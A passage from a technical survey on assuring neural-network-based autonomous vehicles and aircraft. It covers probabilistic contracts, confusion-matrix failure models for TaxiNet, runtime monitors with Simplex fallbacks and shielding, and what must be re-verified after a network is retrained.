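Vin and colleagues' detailed output shows that the baseline behind the weaker result also tests only the perception system and assumes the same 99 per cent for the brakes, although they describe it as testing the car as a whole. A test of the whole car would count a run as a failure only if the car came within 5 m of the one ahead. A distance error slightly above 0.1 m may never cause that, so whole-car testing could have produced a higher bound than either analysis.

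In the baseline, which covered all conditions, 220 of 3,594 valid runs (6.1 per cent) broke the perception contract. In the other analysis, which covered only the harder conditions, 197 of 3,643 did (5.4 per cent). If perception never failed in the easier conditions, the overall rate should have been about 3.6 per cent, and the difference between that and the baseline's 6.1 per cent is too large to be chance. One possible explanation is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes broke a guarantee that the proof assumes. Runs that would have failed in simulation would then count as successes. This difference in failure rates accounts for about 2.5 of the 3 points of improvement, and the larger number of runs accounts for only about half a point.

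### The drone study

A later version of the work adds a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. The drone must never come within 1 m of the wall or the floor, but must keep approaching each of them while it is far away. It makes two estimates of its position, one from satellite navigation and one from a camera combined with motion sensors. The researchers assumed that both estimates are accurate to 0.3 m when satellite reception is good and the horizontal wind is at most 6 m/s, and that the drone's movement differs from its commands by a limited amount in moderate wind. They used Lean to prove the contracts of the controllers and of the filter that combines the estimates.

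All these conditions hold in 53 per cent of the scenes. The tool simulated the drone only in the other 47 per cent.

| | Braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes covered by proof | 35% | 53% |
| Bound after 8 hours, no proof for easier conditions | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Bound after 8 hours, with that proof | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

This comparison is fairer because the baseline tests the whole drone. All 1,752 of the baseline's flights succeeded. In the analysis with the proof, all 1,738 simulated flights succeeded, and another 1,980 scenes counted as successes without simulation. When there are no failures, the bound depends only on the number of scenes, so ordinary testing would have needed about 17 hours to reach 99.81 per cent.

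The gain still depends on assumptions that the calculation treats as certain. If the assumed contracts for the sensors and the drone's movement held jointly in only 99.5 per cent of flights in good conditions, the bound would fall by about 0.27 percentage points, more than the 0.20 points gained.

Vin and colleagues report that the proofs for the braking study took significant manual time, while an AI assistant helped them complete the drone proofs in minutes. Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so AI assistance could greatly reduce the work these proofs require. Lean doesn't check whether the contract expresses what the engineers intended, or whether a sensor meets the guarantee they assumed.

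Both systems use a simple stand-in for a trained network, which takes the true distance or position from the simulator and adds random errors. The studies therefore demonstrate the combination rules on realistic arguments, but they do not show how high a bound a real camera network would reach. A bound of 94.59 per cent also allows a failure in about one run in 18, which no carmaker could accept for emergency braking.

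### Per image or per run

A probability is meaningless for composition until engineers state what it refers to. Suppose a supplier claims that a network's estimate is correct for 99.9 per cent of images. At ten images a second, a one-minute drive contains 600 images. If errors are independent, the probability of a drive without any error is

0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

A network that is correct on 99.9 per cent of images makes at least one error in 45 per cent of one-minute drives. Using the combination rule to combine this per-image figure with a figure of 99 per cent per drive for the brakes would give a meaningless result.

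Errors in successive images usually aren't independent. As few as 40 per cent of drives could be free of errors if each error falls in a different drive, but almost 99.9 per cent could be if all the errors occur in a few very bad drives. Without information about how errors cluster, the team can guarantee only the 40 per cent. To guarantee 99.9 per cent without assuming independence, the network may fail on at most one image in 600,000.

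An average over images can also hide when the errors occur. In the braking example, the image taken when the obstacle is between 25 m and 27 m away matters most. If a one-minute approach contains 600 images and only one is taken in that range, a network could get that image wrong in 60 per cent of approaches and still be right on 99.9 per cent of all images. But if engineers measure a 0.1 per cent error rate on that image alone, the car fails to stop in at most 0.1 per cent of approaches. Deriving the contract from the system requirement therefore also helps with the unit, because it identifies which images matter.

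The stochastic contract for aircraft batteries is easy to misread in a similar way. It requires the charge to be above the limit with 95 per cent probability at each of 20 steps, but the share of runs in which the charge stays above the limit throughout can be lower. If the steps were independent, that share would be only 36 per cent. Battery charge changes slowly, so low readings would tend to cluster, and the real share is probably much higher than 36 per cent.

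ScenicProver avoids the problem within a run by judging each run as a whole, but its claim then depends on the run's length, so flights longer than the simulated ones would need new tests. A bound of 99.81 per cent per flight also falls to about 83 per cent for a hundred independent flights.

### Replacing the network with a table of its errors

Some researchers calculate the probability of an accident without writing a contract for the network. They replace the network with a probabilistic model of its mistakes and analyse the complete system. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification*, a 2025 paper led by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, applies this approach to TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway.

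The researchers divide the distance from the centre line into five intervals and the heading into three, which gives 15 states. They add one error state for an aircraft beyond the limits of 8 m and 35 degrees. For each of the 15 states, they run the network on pictures taken in that state and count how often it gives each possible estimate. These counts form a confusion matrix, with a row for each true state and a column for each estimate. They then divide every entry by its row total to turn the counts into probabilities.

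Each estimate leads to a definite command from the controller, and each command moves the modelled aircraft to a definite new state. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is therefore

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y)

where α(s, y) is the probability of estimate y in state s, and the sum covers all estimates that lead the aircraft from s to s′. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A standard program can calculate how likely it is to reach the error state. The size of the network makes no difference, because only its counts enter the model.

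An average over all pictures can mislead here too. TaxiNet classifies the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright pictures but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. A published extract of the counts covers pictures in which the aircraft is 1.6 to 4.8 m left of the line and pointing straight. In bright light, the network gives the right answer 475 times and wrongly places the aircraft in the middle, pointing straight, 45 times. In the dark, it gives the right answer 125 times and wrongly places the aircraft in the middle, turned to one side, 765 times.

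*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* therefore uses a separate matrix for each lighting condition. A scenario is a period of 20 time steps in one condition. For each scenario, the method calculates the probability of failure from every starting state, and the probability of ending in each of the other states without failing. For two scenarios in a row, the total probability of failure is the probability of failing in the first plus the probability of surviving the first and then failing in the second.

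The table gives the worst-case results for an aircraft that starts in the middle interval and points straight with a probability of at least 90 per cent:

| Light during 40 time steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all pictures | 30.7% |

Using a single matrix instead of a separate one for each lighting condition makes the system look ten times as dangerous in bright light and much too safe in the dark. Preparing both scenarios took about 80 seconds on a laptop, after which the researchers could evaluate any sequence of them almost instantly.

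For an unknown sequence of k scenarios, the method gives the bound

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

This formula looks like the one for independent events, but it depends on a different condition. There must be a set of starting conditions from which every scenario fails with a probability of at most ε and returns the surviving aircraft to the same set. The bound then holds for any order of scenarios. In bright light, with ε = 0.01, the bound on the probability of failure is 9.6 per cent after ten scenarios. When light and dark can alternate freely, the lowest published ε is 0.306, and the bound exceeds 50 per cent after two scenarios.

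The researchers also modelled a small racing car whose network interprets laser scans. The car's worst-case failure probability was 6.9 per cent on a circuit of four right turns and 33.8 per cent on one of four left turns. They warn against taking the absolute figures too literally, since the models are coarse. Designers can still use the contrast to see which turns need work, or which circuits to exclude.

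### Does a broken contract tell engineers nothing?

The Pennsylvania-led team objects that contracts cannot measure a system's safety when a component fails to meet them. This is correct for ordinary contracts. If TaxiNet gives one unacceptable estimate in a run, the proof no longer applies, even if the next estimate is right and the aircraft returns to the line. A network with a constant nonzero error rate will eventually break its contract, so a proof that requires perfect compliance has limited value for long runs.

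Probabilistic contracts resolve part of the objection. If the network meets its contract in 98 per cent of runs and the other components are proved to meet theirs, the system meets its requirement in at least 98 per cent of runs. But this calculation treats every breach as an accident, whether the network is wrong by 4 m once, with no effect, or repeatedly overestimates the distance by 40 m. The true accident rate may be much lower than 2 per cent, but it can't be determined from the contract.

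This objection is strongest against contracts that engineers chose for convenience. A fixed error limit of 3 m on every image excludes many harmless errors, so its breach rate can greatly exceed the accident rate. The weakest assumption, which Păsăreanu and colleagues derived for TaxiNet from the system's limits, excludes far fewer. In their simple aircraft model, the commands alone determine the position, so a sequence of estimates breaks the full contract exactly when it leads to failure, and the probability of a breach equals the probability of failure.

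Engineers can use a confusion matrix to calculate a probability of failure for any network, good or bad, but the result applies only to one combination of network, controller and vehicle model, so it can't bind a supplier the way an error limit can. Engineers can also combine the two methods, using a contract as the requirement for the network and a probabilistic model to estimate how often a breach leads to an accident.

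### When one error follows another

The probabilistic model makes a strong independence assumption. At each time step, it draws a new estimate based only on the current state and lighting condition, regardless of the previous estimate. But glare, a wet patch or worn paint can cause a network to make errors in many successive images.

Suppose that three wrong estimates in a row would take an aircraft off the taxiway, and that one estimate in ten is wrong. If errors are independent, the probability that three given estimates in a row are all wrong is 0.1 per cent. If every error comes from a patch of glare that lasts for several seconds, the probability is close to 10 per cent, nearly a hundred times as high. Clustering makes an accident more likely here, although it helped in the earlier calculation by leaving more drives free of errors. Engineers therefore can't treat independence as a cautious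 assumption.

Separate matrices for bright and dark light remove one source of dependence, since the light stays the same for a whole scenario, but other sources remain within each condition. The position intervals are also coarse, so an aircraft taxiing 1.7 m from the line is in the same state as one 4.7 m away, although the network may perform much better at one distance than at the other. The Pennsylvania-led team acknowledges that its model requires the state and the condition alone to determine the distribution of estimates.

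The model also treats measured frequencies as exact. A mistake that never occurs in 300 pictures has a probability of zero in the matrix, but at 95 per cent confidence its true rate could be as high as 1 per cent. For a rare and dangerous mistake, that difference could dominate the result. ScenicProver's bounds include this uncertainty, and because it tests complete runs, they also include any clustering of errors that the simulator reproduces. Its stand-in sensors draw their errors afresh at each time step, at least for the drone, so the published results don't show how much clustering would matter. To measure clustering for a real network, engineers need recordings of continuous drives or flights, from which they can count how often one error follows another.

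## Monitors and fallbacks for when a contract is broken

Even a network that keeps its contract in 99.9 per cent of runs will sometimes break it, and nobody knows in advance in which run. Engineers can prepare for this by adding a runtime monitor and a fallback. The monitor is a program that checks during operation whether an assumption or guarantee still holds. The fallback is a simpler, verified behaviour, such as braking to a halt, that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm.

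### What a monitor can observe

In the braking car, a light sensor can check the network's assumption of daylight, but nothing can check the 3 m guarantee directly, because the true distance is unknown during operation. Zheng and colleagues give hidden physical states as one reason some properties can't be turned into monitors. Other properties depend on future behaviour or take too long to compute while the system is moving.

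Monitors therefore often look for indirect signs of failure. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a talk about work at the aerospace company Collins, lists four places to look. In the braking car, they would be:

| Place | Sign of failure | What the monitor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network's input | Darkness, a dirty lens | An ordinary image that the network misjudges |
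| Inside the network | Neuron values unlike those behind correct estimates | Errors that produce ordinary values |
| Network's output | Sudden jumps between estimates | A constant error |
| Whole system | A radar shows an obstacle too close | Obstacles that the radar doesn't detect |

Some output checks follow from the contract by arithmetic. At 20 m/s, the distance to a stationary obstacle falls by 2 m between images. If the contract requires every estimate to be within 3 m of the truth, the second of two successive estimates can be at most 8 m lower or 4 m higher than the first. A drop of 15 m therefore proves that at least one estimate broke the contract. But if every estimate is 10 m too long, the differences between them are still correct, so the check never raises an alarm.

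*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) reports the same blind spot. When the researchers added a constant offset to object positions, checks on each object's history didn't detect it. Comparing the positions with sensor data revealed the offset if it was large enough.

A second sensor allows a stronger check. Suppose a radar measures the distance to within 1 m. If the network's estimate differs from the radar's by at most 2 m, it must be within 3 m of the truth, as its contract requires. If they differ by more than 4 m, the network must have broken its contract. Between 2 m and 4 m, the contract may or may not be broken. An alarm set at 2 m catches every breach but sometimes goes off when the estimate is good. Raising the setting to 4 m removes these false alarms but lets through errors of up to 5 m. Engineers can still use the 4 m setting if they raise the controller's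 braking threshold from 30 m to 32 m to allow for the larger error.

A contract that refers only to the network's estimates, like the one derived for TaxiNet, is easier to monitor. *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, 2024) proposes running such derived specifications as monitors on the network's outputs.

### Handing control to a fallback

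The Simplex architecture, developed by Lui Sha and colleagues, is the standard way to connect a monitor to a fallback. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler controller with a safety proof, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The hard part, as for the instructor, is deciding when the simpler controller should take over.

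*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines Simplex with contracts. Its rule lets the current controller continue only if every state the system could reach before the next decision is safe, and every state it could be in at that decision is recoverable. In the braking car, where the fallback is full braking, this gives the familiar limit of 27 m at 20 m/s. If the radar may be off by 1 m, the decision module has to switch to full braking at any reading below 28 m.

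For more complicated vehicles, engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance or during operation. A set calculated in advance is quick to consult, but it has to allow for every condition and so triggers the fallback too early. Calculating during operation takes time but can use current conditions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) does most of the calculation in advance and adapts the result during operation. In a preliminary test, the adaptation took 0.0281 milliseconds on average out of a 50-millisecond control period. The slowest case took 4.13 milliseconds, which is the figure a safety argument has to use.

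Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback traditionally keeps control permanently once it has taken over. Their version can return control to the neural controller and retrain it after a failure. Returning control makes false alarms less disruptive, but the system then needs a second rule for when it is safe to switch back.

The fallback usually needs a safety proof, which rules out many controllers that work well in practice. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

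### Shielding

Simplex takes control away from the learned controller completely, while shielding leaves it in control and only prevents unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places for a shield. A shield in front of the learned controller gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield behind the controller checks the action it chose and substitutes a safe one if that action is unsafe.

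A shield behind the braking controller could enforce the stopping condition from the control proof described earlier. It would replace the controller's command with full braking whenever waiting for the next decision would leave too little road to stop.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a shield in front of the learner. Software calculates the risk of every action in every state of a small grid world and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a limit, such as 0.01 or 0.001. In a world where the agent could slip into lava, shielded agents soon earned high rewards with few violations. An unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but broke the safety rule throughout training.

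Such a shield protects against bad decisions only when the state of the world is known. If the braking car's shield gets the distance from the camera network and the network overestimates it by 10 m, the controller and the shield both use the wrong distance.

### The contract of the wrapped network

A monitor changes what the network has to guarantee. Let R be the set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe. For the car at 20 m/s on a dry road, R contains every state with at least 25 m left. The network and its monitor together can then have this contract:

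- assumption: the monitor's sensors are as accurate as specified, and the run starts in R
- guarantee: at every moment, either all estimates so far are within 3 m of the true distance, or the monitor has raised an alarm while the car was in R

The fallback has its own contract, which guarantees that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle if the fallback takes over in R and the road is dry.

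The proof for the car now has two cases. In a run without an alarm, every estimate is within 3 m, so the controller's original contract applies and the car stops in time. In a run with an alarm, the fallback takes over in R and its contract applies. Neither case depends on how the network computes its estimates. Engineers have to prove that the monitor detects every breach in time and that the fallback works, and the monitor and fallback can both be conventional programs. The car's contract no longer needs to assume daylight and a clean lens, because the network may fail at night as long as the monitor detects the failure.

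This works only if the monitor checks the guarantee itself or the safety of the whole system. If it checks only for daylight, the proof still assumes that the network's error stays within 3 m by day. The contract also allows a monitor that raises an alarm in every run, which would make the car safe but useless. Engineers therefore need a separate limit on false alarms.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a general version of this result. In their setting, a learned component proposes actions and a gate decides which of them may be carried out. Let αₜ be the largest probability that the gate approves any dangerous action at step t, and η the remaining risk in the fallback and the safety proof. Then

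P(violation) ≤ Σ αₜ + η

The bound doesn't change if engineers retrain the learned component, or even if someone replaces it with one designed to cause harm. The approach therefore suits networks that change often. But the gate's risks add up over a run, just as a network's errors on single images do.

The theorem also requires that the learned component cannot bypass the gate, and that the gate determines which actions are safe without using the proposals. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that instead tests each proposal separately and wrongly approves 5 per cent of dangerous ones. Many planners try again after a rejection. If all their proposals are dangerous and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that the gate approves at least one is 40 per cent within 10 attempts and 92 per cent within 50.

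### An aircraft on a taxiway

The team at Collins Aerospace built a demonstration around a neural network that, like TaxiNet, uses camera images to guide an aircraft along the centre line of a runway or taxiway. Simulations of TaxiNet without monitors show why such a system needs protection. In more than 4,000 runs in varied daylight and weather, reported in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the aircraft met its requirement in only 55.2 per cent of runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

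The main monitors in the Collins system don't check the network's estimate. They measure how far the aircraft is from the centre line by other means:

- A satellite navigation monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. The system prefers this one.
- A computer vision monitor finds the centre line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if satellite navigation is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the satellite monitor's position.
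- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier position. The system uses it only if both other monitors are unavailable.

The inertial monitor can help only briefly. For example, a constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration grows into a position error of 8 m after 40 seconds, which equals TaxiNet's permitted distance from the line.

A program called the contingency manager chooses between the commands normal, slow and halt, based on the selected position and where the aircraft would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, and the system uses the result to determine when to resume normal taxiing.

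The team generated the contingency manager and the program that selects the monitor from formal specifications, with proofs that both are correct. It described the architecture in AADL, a standard language for embedded systems, and checked the contracts between components with the AGREE tool. The proofs cover how monitors are selected and how the system responds to an alarm, but not the network, which matches the division of work in the wrapped contract.

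To provoke failures, the team trained one version of the network only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, then trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents individual runs but gives no rates of missed failures or false alarms, so the demonstration shows that the architecture can work, but not how reliably.

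Taxiing is also a favourable case because the aircraft can stop and several conventional methods can measure its position relative to a mapped runway. Cofer asks whether engineers can always define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. The answer is less clear for obstacle detection, because no map shows where the pedestrians are. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck. They derive conditions under which a monitor detecting obstacles can safely use the network's outputs, which runtime assurance normally forbids.

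Collins later worked on collision avoidance in the air, where an aircraft can't stop. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system that predicts the aircraft's path under a neural network's plan and under a backup plan, compares both paths with the other aircraft's predicted path, and selects one of the plans. The tests again included a deliberately defective network.

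### How many failures do monitors catch?

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training, and the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

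The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the operating conditions. The second looked for unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges in the image. The third recorded the ranges of values in the network's last layer during correct detections, and rejected any detection outside them. Converted into shares of the wrong and correct outputs, the results are:

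| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Network's last layer | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors did little better than rejecting images at random. Of the images that passed all three, 17.7 per cent had a wrong output, only slightly less than without a monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors are unsuitable for safety-critical systems because they reject too many correct outputs.

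The image monitor did better on deliberately degraded images, but mostly because it rejected nearly everything. In heavy fog, it rejected 96 per cent of the wrong outputs and 94 per cent of the correct ones. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it rejected correct outputs more often than wrong ones.

These figures may understate how well the monitors would work in a real landing. An output counted as correct only if the network's box around the runway closely matched the true one, so some of the errors might have been harmless. A monitor for a contract derived from the system requirement would need to detect only the dangerous errors.

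*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that locates several points on the runway, from which the system calculates the aircraft's position. A check adapted from satellite navigation rejects outputs whose points don't fit together. An error that shifts all the points consistently could still pass.

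### Why false alarms matter for safety

False alarms may seem to be only a nuisance, but each one makes the system use its fallback, which can also fail. Suppose that:

- the network breaks its guarantee in 0.1 per cent of runs
- the monitor misses 5 per cent of these failures
- the monitor raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of sound runs
- the fallback fails in 1 per cent of the runs in which it takes over

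If every missed failure causes an accident, an accident can happen in three ways:

| What happens | Calculation | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses the failure | 0.1% × 5% | 0.005% |
| Monitor detects the failure, but the fallback fails | 0.1% × 95% × 1% | 0.001% |
| False alarm, and the fallback fails | 99.9% × 2% × 1% | 0.020% |
| Total | | 0.026% |

The monitor and fallback reduce the bound from 0.1 per cent to about 0.026 per cent, and false alarms account for more than three quarters of that remainder. A more sensitive monitor could make the car less safe. If it missed only 1 per cent of failures but raised false alarms in 10 per cent of sound runs, the bound would be 0.102 per cent, slightly higher than with no monitor.

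The fallback's failure rate has to apply to the situations where the fallback is used. If bad weather caused many of the genuine alarms, and the fallback therefore failed in 20 per cent of genuine alarms but only 1 per cent of false ones, the bound would rise to 0.044 per cent.

The monitor's miss rate is the hardest number to measure. At one failure per thousand runs, a team needs about 100,000 runs to see 100 failures. This is a good reason to cause failures deliberately with badly trained networks or degraded images, as both Cofer and Dario and colleagues did, but a monitor may detect these failures more easily than real ones. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor for systems with random behaviour that guarantees a limit on false alarms. This limit would control the largest term in the table, but only experiments can show how well the monitor detects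 real failures.

Better monitors can reduce both kinds of error only if their sensors can tell safe situations from dangerous ones. Suppose that a clear road and a blocked road produce almost the same sensor data, and let δ measure how much the data differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a perfect distinction. If the gate lets the car continue on a clear road with probability 1 − β, it must also let it continue on a blocked road with a probability of at least 1 − β − δ. If that probability may be at most α, then

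α + β + δ ≥ 1

Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how often the gate can let the car continue on clear roads, which holds for any fixed way of collecting data and approving actions. With δ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the limit is 11 per cent of clear roads, and only better sensor data would raise it.

### Late alarms and states without a fallback

An alarm that comes too late counts as a missed failure. To avoid false alarms, engineers might require three bad estimates in a row before the monitor reacts. In the braking car, the third comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and the car travels 4 m in that time. If the first bad estimate comes at 28 m, the fallback starts at 24 m and the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. Raising the controller's braking threshold from 30 m to 34 m would restore the margin, because the car would already be braking if the first bad estimate came at 29 m or less.

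Other situations have no safe fallback, no matter how early the alarm comes. One is the earlier example in which a lorry reveals a broken-down car 20 m ahead. Another occurs during take-off, when an aircraft becomes too fast to stop on the remaining runway and a halt command would be dangerous. Cofer lists the decision to abandon a take-off or landing among the problems that followed the taxiing demonstration.

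The switching rule handles some of these cases by acting earlier. Wan and colleagues count an action as acceptable only if the fallback remains possible afterwards, so the gate would block any action that leads to a state with no way out. For the braking car, this could mean slowing down before it passes a lorry that might hide an obstacle. The rule can't be this strict for an aircraft, which could never take off if it always had to be able to stop. The aircraft needs a different fallback for each phase, such as continuing the take-off on conventional instruments. If a phase has no fallback, safety during that phase depends on the network's own failure rate, which the monitor can't reduce.

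## What must be checked again after a change

Developers will probably replace the braking network many times during the car's life. They may also change the controller, the contracts and the conditions in which the car is allowed to drive. Contracts save work after a change because the proof for the whole car refers to each part only through its contract.

### Why the system proof survives a replacement

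In a safety argument built on contracts, engineers first show that each part satisfies its own contract. They then compose the contracts and show that the result refines the contract for the whole car. This second step uses no facts about the parts except their contracts.

Let (A, G) be the old network's contract. A new network M satisfies a contract (A′, G′) that refines it, so A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. Then M also satisfies the old contract:

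M ∩ A ⊆ M ∩ A′ ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

The first step holds because A′ covers everything in A, the second because M satisfies its own contract, and the third because G′ is at least as strict as G. The whole second layer therefore applies to the new network, and the proofs for the controller and the vehicle are unaffected. The team only has to show that the new network satisfies its contract.

This works only if the team knows everything that each result depends on. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), a paper on the joint design of hardware and software for AI, describes a system that stores definitions, assumptions and proofs in a graph of their dependencies. After a change, the system rechecks the changed entries and everything that depends on them. The remaining proofs stay valid as long as the graph contains no cycles and no dependency is missing.

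In a car, it is easy to overlook dependencies that the contracts leave out. If the network and the controller share a processor, a larger network may delay the controller's commands even though its own estimates are accurate and on time. None of the contracts in the braking example mentions the processor, so the engineers would have to add a limit on computing time to the network's guarantee and to the controller's assumption.

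### Three retrained braking networks

The original network's error is at most 3 m, and the controller brakes fully at the first estimate of 30 m or less. The car needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s and travels 2 m between images.

If the new network's error is at most 2 m in the same conditions and it still produces ten estimates a second, its contract refines the old one, and the other parts need no further work. The team could lower the threshold to 29 m so that the car brakes later, but it would then have to recheck the controller.

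If the network's error can now reach 4 m, it may estimate just over 30 m when the true distance is just over 26 m. By the next image, the car has only 24 m left and could hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. The threshold therefore has to rise to 25 + 2 + 4 = 31 m, and the team has to recheck the controller with the new threshold and the weaker assumption. The controller can still guarantee that braking starts with at least 25 m left, so the vehicle's proof and the contract for the whole car remain valid. The disadvantage is that the car may now brake for an obstacle 35 m away, compared with 33 m before.

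The team could instead keep the 30 m threshold and limit the speed to 19.6 m/s. The car then travels 1.96 m between images and needs 24.01 m to stop. With the 4 m error, the total is 29.97 m, just under the threshold. This change affects more contracts, because the speed limit and the required braking distance appear in several of them.

Perhaps neither change is necessary. The condition derived earlier from the system requirement was that the estimate be at most 30 m whenever the true distance is between 25 m and 27 m. A network whose 4 m errors occur only for obstacles more than 40 m away can satisfy this condition. The team would have to redo the controller's proof once with this looser assumption, but could then install any later network that meets it. A contract that demands more than the system needs creates extra work after harmless changes.

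**The new network's error is at most 3 m, but only in daylight.** Suppose the old network also kept to 3 m at dusk and the car's contract covers dusk. The new network's contract adds the assumption of daylight, so it doesn't refine the old one. The manufacturer can remove dusk from the car's operating conditions, in which case the other proofs remain valid but the car can be used less. Or the engineers can add a light sensor as a monitor, with a fallback for dusk, and prove that both work. They could keep the old network as the fallback, since the evidence for its accuracy at dusk is still valid.

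### What each kind of change affects

The table applies the same reasoning to other changes. It covers only worst-case proofs, which hold in every situation the assumption allows. Probabilities measured in tests are less likely to remain valid after a change.

| Change | Check again | Proofs that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New network, same or stricter contract | The network | Controller, vehicle and composition |
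| New network, weaker contract | The network, every part that relied on the lost guarantee, and the composition | Parts that did not rely on it |
| New controller, same contract | The controller | Network, vehicle and composition |
| Stricter guarantee, such as 2 m instead of 3 m | The part that provides it | All other parts and the composition |
| Looser guarantee, such as 4 m instead of 3 m | Every part that relies on it, and the composition | The part that provides it |
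| Wider operating conditions | Every part whose assumption doesn't cover them, and the composition | Parts whose assumptions already cover them |
| Narrower operating conditions | Nothing | All |

The last row illustrates the difference between proofs and probabilities. In an earlier example, a network failed once in 10,000 approaches by day and once in 50 at night. If an operator restricts cars with this network to night work, the operating conditions become narrower, but the failure rate rises to 2 per cent.

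If the controller is a conventional program, the team may not even have to recheck all of it. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for programs in a subset of C. After an edit, the tool analyses only the part of the program whose meaning the edit affects. On programs with full annotations, such as preconditions and postconditions for every function, it was faster than repeating the whole proof. When annotations were missing, the gain varied with the program's structure and the position of the edit.

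### Reusing the old proof of a network

The new network always needs its own check, but reusing parts of the old proof can shorten it. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) describes several ways to do this, developed as part of the FOCETA project.

One method starts from the bounds that a verifier calculated for every layer of the old network. The verifier then checks, for each layer of the new network, that inputs within their old bounds produce outputs within theirs. If every layer passes and the final output is within its permitted range, the new network satisfies the contract. The bounds act as small contracts between layers, so engineers can replace a layer if the new one meets its bounds, just as they can replace a component if the new one meets its contract. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel.

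A similar method helps when the network stays the same but has to accept a wider range of inputs. In Cheng and Yan's example, two inputs between −1 and 1 give an upper bound of 12 for a neuron in the second layer. Raising the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1 increases this bound to 12.4, which the old proof doesn't cover. But an exact calculation for the first two layers shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the old proof still applies to the later layers.

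A third method uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If the constant is 100 and every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, the output can move at most 2 beyond its old range. If the old outputs lay between 1 and 8, the new ones must lie between −1 and 10, so the network still meets a contract that allows −10 to 10.

Cheng and Yan tested the approach on a one-tenth-scale car whose network chooses the next point to drive towards from a camera image. Rechecking the network for a wider input range took 0.16 to 5.27 per cent of the original verification time. Rechecking slightly retrained versions took 4.19 to 37.52 per cent, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The proofs covered only the layers after the convolutional ones, which process the image itself and did not change during retraining. In the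 worst case, the first layer already exceeds its old bounds and the team has to verify everything again.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses a different part of the proof, the case splits. IVAN records the splits made by a branch-and-bound solver as a tree, removes those that helped little, and starts the new network's proof from the remaining cases. In a small example, a fresh proof required nine bound calculations and IVAN required three. IVAN still proves every remaining case for the new network, so an unsuitable tree can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

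The tests used classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, as well as the ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance:

| Change to the network | Network size | Speed compared with a fresh proof |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits | 512–9,508 neurons | 1.25–4.43 times as fast |
| ACAS Xu, weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits | 300 neurons | 3.8 times as fast on average |
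| Image classifiers, every weight changed by 2% | 512–9,508 neurons | 1.29–1.97 times as fast |
| Image classifiers, every weight changed by 5% | 512–9,508 neurons | 0.57–1.57 times as fast |
| Image classifiers, every weight changed by 10% | 512–9,508 neurons | 0.57–1.05 times as fast |

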